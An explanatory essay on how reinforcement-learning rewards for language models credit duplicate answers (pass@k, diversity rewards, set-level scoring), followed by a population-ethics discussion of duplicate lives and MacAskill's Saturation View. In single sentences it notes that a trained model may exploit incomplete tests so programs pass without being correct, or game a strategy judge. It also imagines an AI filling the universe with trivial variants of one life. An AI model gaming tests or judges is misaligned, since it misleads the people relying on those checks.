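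Strange or useless responses may also get large weights because they have no close neighbours, so comparisons with them count for more. The weighted scores still follow a form of Borda count, so they don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and simulate the annotators. The annotators' preferences followed the pattern in the proof, with romance as A, art as B and food as C. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons covered these three topics, and a second also included descriptions of restaurants, near-copies of the food descriptions. With standard fitting, adding the restaurant descriptions changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art, as the theory predicts. With the weights, the averages barely changed.

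This test used one question and preferences chosen to cause the problem. Nobody knows how often near-copies change the ranking in real preference data, and Procaccia and colleagues leave that open.

### Four copies of a correct program

A programmer who can run tests may ask a model for several programs and keep any that passes. The usual measure of success is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs is correct.

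Ordinary training with verifiable rewards adds up the correct answers in a group. Four copies of one correct program receive a total reward of 4, and so do four different correct programs. A pass@4 objective gives a reward of 1 in both cases. Yunhao Tang and colleagues proposed training on this objective in 2025 with *leave-one-out* credit, which is the group's reward minus its reward without that answer. A single correct answer gets 1, but if two or more are correct, each gets 0 because removing any one of them leaves the group's reward unchanged.

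PKPO, a method by Christian Walder and Deep Karkhanis, makes this less abrupt. It samples a larger group and averages the leave-one-out credit over all the smaller groups of k answers inside it. For four samples, and before subtracting any baseline, each correct answer gets:

| Correct answers among the four | Sum | Leave-one-out, k = 4 | PKPO, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
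| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training on pass@k also concentrates on problems the model rarely solves and almost stops reinforcing its usual solutions to the rest. If the model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so the gradient is that of ordinary training multiplied by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 10, this factor is 6.3 if the model solves the problem 5% of the time, but only 0.02 if it solves it half the time.

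Neither objective compares the programs with each other. A model that always wrote the same correct program would get the highest score under both, so any difference in variety has to come from how the two objectives distribute credit while the model still makes mistakes.

### Measuring repetition with a plagiarism detector

*Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with JPlag, a tool that universities use to detect copied code. JPlag compares the structure of two programs and largely ignores variable names, formatting and comments. The paper defines diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of programs.

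They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on three benchmarks. MBPP contains short Python exercises, while Code-Contest and TACO-Cobalt contain competition problems. After training, each model wrote 200 programs for every test problem. With 915 test problems and three models, each method had 2,745 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version:

| Training reward | Pass@1 gain | Pass@10 gain | Pass@100 gain | Diversity rose | Diversity fell |
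|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of correct answers | 9.5 | 11.5 | 10.6 | 36.1% | 57.2% |
| Pass@k, leave-one-out | 4.5 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 66.9% | 32.4% |
| PKPO | 7.2 | 14.9 | 15.5 | 60.0% | 38.9% |
| Sum plus anti-redundancy reward | 16.4 | 19.7 | 17.3 | 77.4% | 22.6% |

The gains are in percentage points. The plain sum usually made the programs more alike, though diversity fell by only 0.046 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two pass@k methods usually made them less alike without any reward for variety. The leave-one-out method may have been at a disadvantage because it used groups of 10 programs, while the others used 32.

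The last row is Le Bronnec and colleagues' own method, which adds the group's JPlag diversity, times a weight, to the number of correct programs. Each program gets leave-one-out credit for the diversity part. In a group with two identical programs and a third that has nothing in common with them, the average similarity is 1/3, so diversity is 2/3. Removing the third program would lower diversity to 0, so it gets a credit of 2/3. Removing one of the copies would raise diversity to 1, so each copy gets −1/3.

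The method's average gain in pass@1 comes mostly from MBPP, which supplied 500 of the 915 problems. On that benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 93.2% with the method and 72.4% with the plain sum. On the competition problems, the difference in pass@1 ranged from −0.3 to 3.4 points. The benefit for repeated sampling was clearer. Over five training runs of Qwen3-4B on TACO-Cobalt, average pass@10 was 46.7% with the anti-redundancy reward and 40.8% without it, with standard deviations below 1.5 points.

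Surprisingly, a reward for variety improves the accuracy of single answers. A plausible reason is that a model that keeps trying different programs finds correct ones for more of the training problems, but the experiments don't test this. Le Bronnec and colleagues acknowledge that the model may learn to exploit incomplete tests, in which case some of the programs would pass without being correct.

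Several checks suggest that the kind of variety matters. Sampling more randomly after ordinary training raised Qwen3-4B's pass@100 on MBPP from 90.0% to 92.4%, compared with 99.3% for the anti-redundancy reward. In shorter experiments, a reward for using different words and symbols raised pass@1 from 75.1% to 86.5%. Rewards for general randomness or for distance between embeddings made little difference. The correct programs also became more varied, so the extra diversity didn't come only from new kinds of mistakes.

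When Le Bronnec and colleagues removed the correctness reward and kept the diversity reward, Qwen3-4B's programs quickly became more diverse, but their success rate collapsed, since there are many more ways to write a broken program than a working one.

### Scoring a whole set of answers

Adding a diversity score to a correctness score lets one compensate for the other, as with helpfulness and harmlessness. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, multiply them instead. A language model sorts the answers by reasoning strategy, and the score of a set is

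(share of answers that are correct) × (number of strategies / number of answers)

The table compares this score with the sum and with pass@4:

| Set of four answers | Sum | Pass@4 | Poly-EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, same strategy | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Three correct with one strategy, one wrong with another | 3 | 1 | 0.375 |
| All correct, four strategies | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All wrong, four strategies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

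Variety adds nothing to the score if every answer is wrong. But replacing a correct copy with a wrong answer that uses a new strategy raises the score from 0.25 to 0.375. Orney and colleagues intend this, because a promising approach may fail several times before it works. Under pass@k, by contrast, a wrong answer never gets a positive advantage. The model may learn to produce approaches that look new to the judge but never lead to a correct answer.

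They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and compared the product with ordinary GRPO and with GRPO plus a diversity bonus based on the same sorting of strategies. Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20% on the test sets. With as few as 32 attempts per problem, the untrained model began to outperform both GRPO versions because they had lost so much variety. The number of different successful strategies fell with ordinary GRPO, stayed about level with the added bonus, and rose with Poly-EPO. The same model judged the strategies for both the reward and this measurement, so the rise may partly reflect that model's biases. Poly-EPO also distributes credit differently from the added bonus, so multiplication may not explain the whole advantage.

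*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the addition but uses a diversity score with diminishing returns. Each answer contributes −log(1 + m) to the score, where m is its average similarity to the others in its group. Raising m from 0 to 0.1 lowers that contribution by 0.095, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by 0.051. The score thus rewards keeping unusual answers distinct more than spreading out answers that are crowded together. The method then multiplies each answer's leave-one-out effect on the group's average score by a weight and adds the result to the answer's usual advantage.

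Li and colleagues added this term to GRPO, GSPO and DAPO when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.2% to 52.8% with GRPO, from 48.4% to 51.1% with GSPO, and from 51.7% to 53.8% with DAPO. They also tested a smaller model on Countdown, where the task is to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. The number of problems for which the model found at least two different correct solutions rose from 351 to 415.

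Both methods depend on a measure of similarity, and it is easy to choose a poor one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids comparing separate samples by training a model to list several answers in one response. The reward is still the number of correct answers, but a second reward penalises repeats, so the sum is over distinct answers.

With three answers per response, the model produced an average of 1.35 correct programs on MBPP, compared with 0.98 from three samples of a model trained on single answers. The lists also used less than half as many tokens. Puri and colleagues measured the diversity of programs by whether their syntax trees differed, which is a weak test. In one of their examples of a diverse list, two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, differing mainly in which intermediate results they store.

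Another solution is to reward usefulness directly. In *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026), a model makes several attempts at a problem, reads them and writes a final answer. Only the final answer earns a reward, and each attempt gets credit according to how well the sets of attempts containing it worked. A repeated attempt gets credit if it helps the model reach the right answer, for instance by confirming a doubtful result, and the method doesn't need a formula for how similar two attempts are. Hamid and colleagues report up to 15% higher performance than GRPO when the models could combine several attempts.

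### When a copy deserves full credit

If each user sees one answer, a correct copy is worth as much as the original. The answers in a training group then represent separate times someone asks the question, and a user doesn't benefit less because another user received the same text.

Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest. Users who see a single answer should prefer the second model, which is right 60% of the time rather than 50%. A programmer who can test ten answers should prefer the first, whose pass@10 is 99.9%, while the second stays at 60%. Without a way to recognise a correct answer, a user with ten different programs may be no better off than with one.

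Training a model to give several answers can make its first answer worse. On a medical diagnosis task, Puri and colleagues' method raised their measure of correct diagnoses from 0.62 to 0.79 but lowered the accuracy of the top diagnosis from 50% to 42%. In Le Bronnec and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B on TACO-Cobalt, pass@1 was 29.2% after training on the sum and 15.8% after training on pass@k with leave-one-out credit.

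Yet SetPO and the anti-redundancy reward often improved single answers too. A copy can be as valuable to the user as a new solution and still teach the model less. A developer who cares only about single answers might therefore reward variety during training, provided they choose the final model by its pass@1.

Other tasks need responses to repeat in particular proportions. A model that simulates survey respondents should repeat a common opinion more often than a rare one, so penalising every repeat would be wrong. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that models often fail at this even when they can describe the right proportions. Asked to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

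Their method gives each response a reward of

2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other responses with that outcome)

If the target is a fair coin and a group contains three heads and one tail, each head gets −0.33 and the tail gets 1. Copies lose credit only when they are too common for the target. After training, the probability of heads for the biased coin fell to 4.1%. On kinds of distribution that the model hadn't seen in training, the median error fell from 0.59 to 0.38, where 0 is as accurate as a perfect sampler.

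Scoring the group as a whole didn't work, because GRPO gets no training signal when every response has the same reward. Arabi and colleagues tried splitting 256 responses into four subgroups and comparing the subgroups' scores, but on most of the training distributions the typical error was the same at the end of training as at the start. Poly-EPO also scores whole sets, but its sets overlap. Each response gets the average score of all the sets that contain it, so responses in the same group can receive different credit.

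## Duplicate lives and experiences: the total view and the Saturation View

Whether a repeated answer deserves full credit depends on how people will use it. The question is harder for lives, because a life can be good for the person who lives it even if it's of no use to anyone else. Suppose two people on distant planets live the same happy life, down to every thought and sensation. Is the second life worth as much as the first?

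The total view ranks worlds by their sum of wellbeing, so two lives at wellbeing 10 add up to 20 whether they are identical or completely different.

### Running one life many times

Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, describes a case in which this matters. Alice, Bob and others are 21 and dying of a disease that has spared their brains. We can scan their brains and let them live on as software in a rich simulated world. The computers are isolated and nothing in them is random, so every copy of Alice lives the same life and never learns of the others. On the total view, if each life is worth V, running Alice N times is worth NV, the same as running N different people once each. Copying software is probably cheaper than scanning more brains, so the total view favours the copies of Alice.

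Kent considers two contrary views. On *replication futility*, the extra copies add nothing, and on *replication inferiority*, they add less than different people would. The usual reason for diminishing returns, that people tire of a good as they get more of it, doesn't apply to copies of a person. Kent still finds it hard to believe that a billion copies of Alice are as good as a billion different people. Part of this intuition may be about fairness, since Alice gets every life and Bob gets none.

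A gamble raises the same question without involving fairness. In Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009), humanity lives in a simulation that runs in 100 identical copies. The operators can keep one copy for certain, or take a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and otherwise lose everything. Both options keep one copy on average, so maximising the expected total gives no reason to prefer either. Wei Dai prefers the certain copy. A reply to the post points out that calling this risk aversion doesn't explain it. People avoid risking money because extra money matters less to them the more they have, so we would still need a reason why extra copies matter less.

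### One experience or two?

One possible reason is that identical brains share a single experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls this view *Unification* and argues instead for *Duplication*, the view that two brains in the same state have two experiences.

If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so we couldn't object to it on that ground. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, because every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. Under Unification, nobody could then ever cause a new pain or pleasure. Whether your brain produced any experience would also depend on what brains in distant galaxies were doing. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain is ever in, and stop at 10:34.

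These are good reasons to count two experiences, but they don't show that two are worth twice as much as one. As Kent notes, someone can accept that the repeated lives are distinct and still think the repetition is worthless.

Unification also makes tiny differences too important. Combined with the total view, it implies that an exact copy of a happy life adds no value, but a copy in which one object is a slightly different shade adds as much as an entirely new life. Kent argues that any discount for exact copies should apply almost fully to near-copies. Otherwise, an AI system instructed to maximise the number of distinct lives could pick the life that is easiest to run and fill the universe with trivial variations on it. Avoiding this requires a measure of how similar two lives are.

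### Why Pareto and Anonymity favour copies

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes a theory that uses such a measure, which he is developing with Christian Tarsney. The draft starts by comparing two worlds of the same size. In Variety, people lead excellent and very different lives. In Homogeneity, everyone is a copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles together imply the opposite:

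- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, and one is better for some of them and worse for none, it is the better world.
- Anonymity: if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains three people, at 8, 9 and 10, and Homogeneity contains three people at 10. Raising the first two people in Variety to 10 improves that world, by Pareto. The improved world is exactly as good as Homogeneity, by Anonymity, because both have three people at 10. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

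This argument doesn't depend on adding up value, and it applies just as well to the view that the best world has the highest average wellbeing. A theory that values variety therefore has to consider what the lives are like, as well as replace the sum.

Some readers of the Forethought newsletter objected that if friendships with different people are part of a good life, people in Homogeneity are either deceived about their friends or worse off than they seem. Copying a whole community at a time, which Kent allows for, largely avoids this problem.

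### How the Saturation View works

The Saturation View calculates a world's value in four steps:

1. Give every possible type of life or experience a place in a "landscape", with similar types close together. Wellbeing is not part of the type.
2. Let each life add *intensity* to its own place and to nearby places, in proportion to its wellbeing.
3. At each place, convert the total intensity into value with a curve φ that rises more and more slowly towards a limit.
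4. Do this separately for lives with positive and negative wellbeing, and subtract the negative total from the positive one.

If the landscape has a finite number of places s, this gives

V = Σ C(s) × [φ(I⁺(s)) − φ(I⁻(s))]

where I⁺ and I⁻ are the positive and negative intensities and C(s) is the most that a place can contribute. The full version replaces the sum with an integral.

The Forethought draft illustrates this with a 3-by-3 grid, in which eight coloured cells surround a grey one. The wellbeing of a life in a coloured cell is split equally among that cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally, which is four cells in total for a corner and six for the middle of a side. Lives with wellbeing between −0.01 and 0.01 belong in the grey cell and affect only that cell. Every C(s) is 1, and φ(x) = x/(x + 1).

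Suppose there are two red lives at 3 and 5, a purple life at 6 and a turquoise life at −4. Red and turquoise are in corners, and purple is in the middle of a side, next to red. The red lives add 8/4 = 2 to each of four cells, and the purple life adds 6/6 = 1 to those four and two more:

| Cells | Intensity in each | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that red and purple both reach | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
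| Two that only purple reaches | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Four that turquoise reaches | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |

The world's value is 2. Without the others, the red lives would be worth 2.67 and the purple life 3, but together they are worth 4 because they overlap. Value is therefore additive over cells rather than lives, just as the value of the meals was additive over flavours.

Copies soon add very little. The first purple life at 6 adds 3, an identical second one adds 1, and the tenth adds 0.05. Purple lives reach only six cells, so any number of them is worth less than 6, while varied lives can approach 9. If total wellbeing is 240, purple copies are worth 5.85, and lives spread equally over the eight colours are worth 8.64.

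The full view is meant to be much less sensitive to small numbers. MacAskill suggests a curve such as x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), which stays within about 0.01% of a straight line until it is halfway to its limit. In a May 2026 reply to readers, also titled *The Saturation View*, MacAskill wrote that a second copy or a near-copy of a happy life is worth almost as much as the first. This avoids Unification's sharp distinction between exact copies and near-copies.

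### Lives barely worth living

The total view implies that for any world full of wonderful lives, a large enough world of lives barely worth living is better. For example, a world of a million people at welfare level 100 is worse than a world of 11 billion at 0.01. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. *Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas, 2016) describes it as the most famous difficulty for the principle that more good lives means more good.

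In the grid, barely good lives add value only in the grey cell, so any number of them is worth less than 1. A single purple life at 6 is worth 3. Even a single purple life at 1.2 is worth more than any number of barely good lives, which seems too extreme in the other direction. A larger landscape could give barely good lives more room to add value.

Diminishing returns alone would not avoid the conclusion. If φ(x) were log(1 + x), which has no upper limit, the purple life would be worth 6 × log 2, and it would take just over 63,000 lives at 0.001 to outweigh it, compared with just over 6,000 on the total view. *Eigenism* (2026), another recent proposal, also relies on a limit. It divides credit for whatever lives have in common among everyone who shares it, so the total contribution of barely happy newcomers can't grow without bound.

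The Saturation View also needs *low-welfare confinement*, the assumption that the best possible world of barely good lives is worth less than the best possible world of better lives. If barely good lives could cover the whole landscape, enough of them would approach the maximum value and the Repugnant Conclusion would return. The Forethought draft openly defends the assumption partly because it prevents this, which makes it less impressive that the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

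The draft also gives an independent reason why barely good experiences may have less variety. Some kinds of experience, such as riding a bicycle, can be barely pleasant, but others, such as a flash of creative insight, can't. This argument works less well for whole lives. A life with great joys and almost equally great suffering can be barely good overall, and such "rollercoaster" lives could be as varied as any others.

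MacAskill therefore leans towards counting experiences instead of lives. The view then implies that enough rollercoaster lives can be better than many wonderful ones, which he doesn't find repugnant. People who do will think the view still has the same problem in a different form.

### Very small chances of very large gains

The total view can also favour a series of gambles that will almost certainly end with nothing. Suppose we can choose between a good outcome for certain and a gamble with a 99.9% chance of ten times as much wellbeing and a 0.1% chance of none. The gamble looks better. Repeating the trade 50,000 times leaves about a 2-in-10²² chance of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the original wellbeing, and otherwise nothing. Each trade multiplies the expected total by 9.99, so someone who maximises the expected total accepts every trade.

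On the Saturation View, the trades eventually stop being worthwhile. If every lit cell starts with an intensity of 1, the first three trades raise it to 1,000. Another tenfold increase would raise the value by less than 0.1%, which doesn't make up for the extra 0.1% risk of losing everything.

Because value has an upper limit, a small enough chance of any outcome can never outweigh a good outcome that is certain. In the grid, a 1% chance of any outcome is worth less than 0.09, while the purple life is worth 3. The view gets this result without violating the axioms of expected utility or ignoring small probabilities.

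### Lives long ago and far away

The Saturation View isn't separable, so lives that we can't affect can change which of our options is better. Suppose we can create either a red life with wellbeing 8 or a life with wellbeing 4 in the opposite corner of the grid. In an empty world, the red life is better, because it adds 2.67 in value and the other life adds 2. But if a vanished civilisation had red lives with a total wellbeing of 40, the red life adds 0.06 and the other life adds 1.51.

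On the Saturation View, the value of creating a life can depend on which lives have already existed, so we might need to study ancient Egypt before deciding which lives to create. That seems strange, but the Forethought draft replies that anyone who values variety has to accept some dependence on the past. If trillions of replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, it would be natural to prefer something new. The dependence also arises only between similar lives. If no life in one group is similar to any life in another, the values of the two groups simply add. This will be true of most small groups if each life is similar to only a tiny share of possible lives.

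MacAskill compares the total view to Newtonian mechanics, which is accurate in normal conditions and fails in extreme ones. This comparison makes the objection less pressing in ordinary cases but can't remove it. The Repugnant Conclusion also involves enormous numbers, so someone who rejects the total view because of it can't dismiss other cases for being unusual.

### Large worlds make value nearly additive

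Tarsney and Thomas found that many non-additive theories behave like additive ones if enough people exist whom our choices don't affect. For example, the average view ranks one life at 10 above ten lives at 2 if nobody else exists. But if there are also 1,000 lives at 0, adding the one life raises the average to 0.010 and adding the ten lives raises it to 0.020, so the average view ranks the ten lives higher, as the total view does.

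In general, adding a group X to a background population Z changes the average by

|X| × (average of X − average of Z) / (|X| + |Z|)

where |X| and |Z| are the numbers of people. When Z is huge, the denominator is almost the same for every option. The ranking then depends on a sum in which each new life counts by how far it is above the background average.

A large background population can greatly affect how much an average utilitarian cares about the future. Tarsney and Thomas compare ensuring that 10¹⁷ future people exist at welfare level 2 with raising 10 billion present people from 1 to 1.5. Without a background population, average utilitarianism makes the first about twice as valuable. With a background of 10²⁰ lives at an average welfare of 0, the first is about 40 million times as valuable, almost exactly as on the total view. The real background population may be large enough to matter,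 since by a conservative estimate 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out.

Their theorems don't cover the Saturation View, because they apply only to theories in which value depends solely on how many lives there are at each level of wellbeing. But the same method of fixing a background and looking at marginal gains gives a similar result. In the grid, a small amount of extra intensity in a cell that already has intensity x adds about 1/(1 + x)² of value per unit. The combined value of small additions is therefore close to the sum of their separate values, but with a different weight for each type of life.

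These weights still depend on distant lives. If all cells are very bright, a cell twice as intense as another has a quarter of its weight. With the straighter curve MacAskill suggests, it has only 1/2,048. The curve that makes the view nearly additive in small worlds therefore makes it more sensitive to the background in saturated ones.

We could try to ignore everyone our choices can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that two agents at different times, with the same theory and information, might then work against each other and reach a result that both consider worse than one they could have had.

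The Saturation View faces a harder problem still if the universe is infinite. If every type of good experience already occurs infinitely often, each type already contributes its maximum value and further happiness adds nothing. This is close to the result that led Bostrom to reject Unification. The Forethought draft accepts that we may well live in such a world and leans towards using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small ones, so that another happy life adds an infinitesimal amount. But any ordinary difference in expected value outweighs an infinitesimal one, so anyone who thought the universe might not be saturated would base their decisions almost entirely on that possibility.

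### When suffering becomes cheap

If suffering has diminishing returns too, additional suffering matters less when similar suffering is common. In the grid, the first turquoise life at −4 lowers the world's value by 2, the second by 0.67 and the 101st by 0.0004. A barely good life at 0.001 adds 0.001 if there are no other good lives. So in a world with only 100 turquoise lives, adding a 101st along with that barely good life makes the world better.

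The Forethought draft calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers it part of the strongest case against the view. In arguing against Unification, Bostrom found it implausible that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy exists elsewhere. His argument applies here too, since the 101st victim suffers as much as the first.

Adding up suffering without a limit would avoid the problem, but it would once again let a tiny chance of enough suffering outweigh a near-certain utopia. Enough barely bad lives could also make a world worse than one full of extreme suffering, even if the barely bad lives came with a huge number of blissful ones.

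MacAskill argues that every theory that limits how bad things can get has a similar problem if it maximises expected value. Suppose we are equally likely to be in an empty universe or one that already contains enormous suffering. An action would create one barely good life in the empty universe or a trillion suffering lives in the other. If the second universe is close enough to the limit, the theory favours the action.

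Some readers also disliked the implication that varied tortures are worse than the same torture repeated. MacAskill replied in May that the view could treat all suffering as one type. That removes the implication, but if the total badness of suffering still has a limit, additional suffering would count for little in more cases, because every kind of suffering would reduce the weight of every other kind.

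### Who benefits from variety?

Elliott Thornley, commenting on the Forethought newsletter, considers Homogeneity obviously better, because moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. The Saturation View also violates Pareto indifference, one of Harsanyi's premises, because changing the types of lives in a world can change its value even if everyone's wellbeing stays the same.

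The sacrifice can be very large. In the grid, eight people of different colours at 2.5 each are worth 6.04, more than any number of purple copies, however happy. The value of copies is also limited under the full view, though it would take far more people to exceed that limit.

MacAskill replies that Variety is better because of the pattern of value in the world, not because each person is better off. Strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or the natural environment beyond what they do for people. This is a fair reply to someone who already believes in such values, but it gives others no reason to accept them.

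Another reader worried that the view favours inequality. MacAskill answered that inequality is never good in itself if variety stays the same. But on this view, a benefit can still add more value when it goes to someone who is already better off. Suppose ten similar people have a wellbeing of 4 each, and one person in the opposite corner of the grid has 8. Another unit of wellbeing for that person adds about ten times as much value as a unit for one of the ten. MacAskill's draft acknowledges this problem and gives it as a major reason to count experiences instead of lives.

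The most direct argument for valuing variety across lives starts with the value of variety within one life. Offered a very long life, most people would probably choose many different wonderful experiences over endlessly repeating the single best one, even if they could never get bored. Some moments would be worse than they could have been, but the life as a whole may be better. If the boundaries between people don't matter morally, as many utilitarians believe, then variety across lives could make the world better in the same way.

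The analogy leaves out an important difference. A person who chooses a varied life gets all of its experiences, while no one gets all the experiences in a varied world. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, we may all be living one life, but he doesn't want to rely heavily on that idea. Without it, someone who accepts the Saturation View has to believe a world can be better without being better for anyone.
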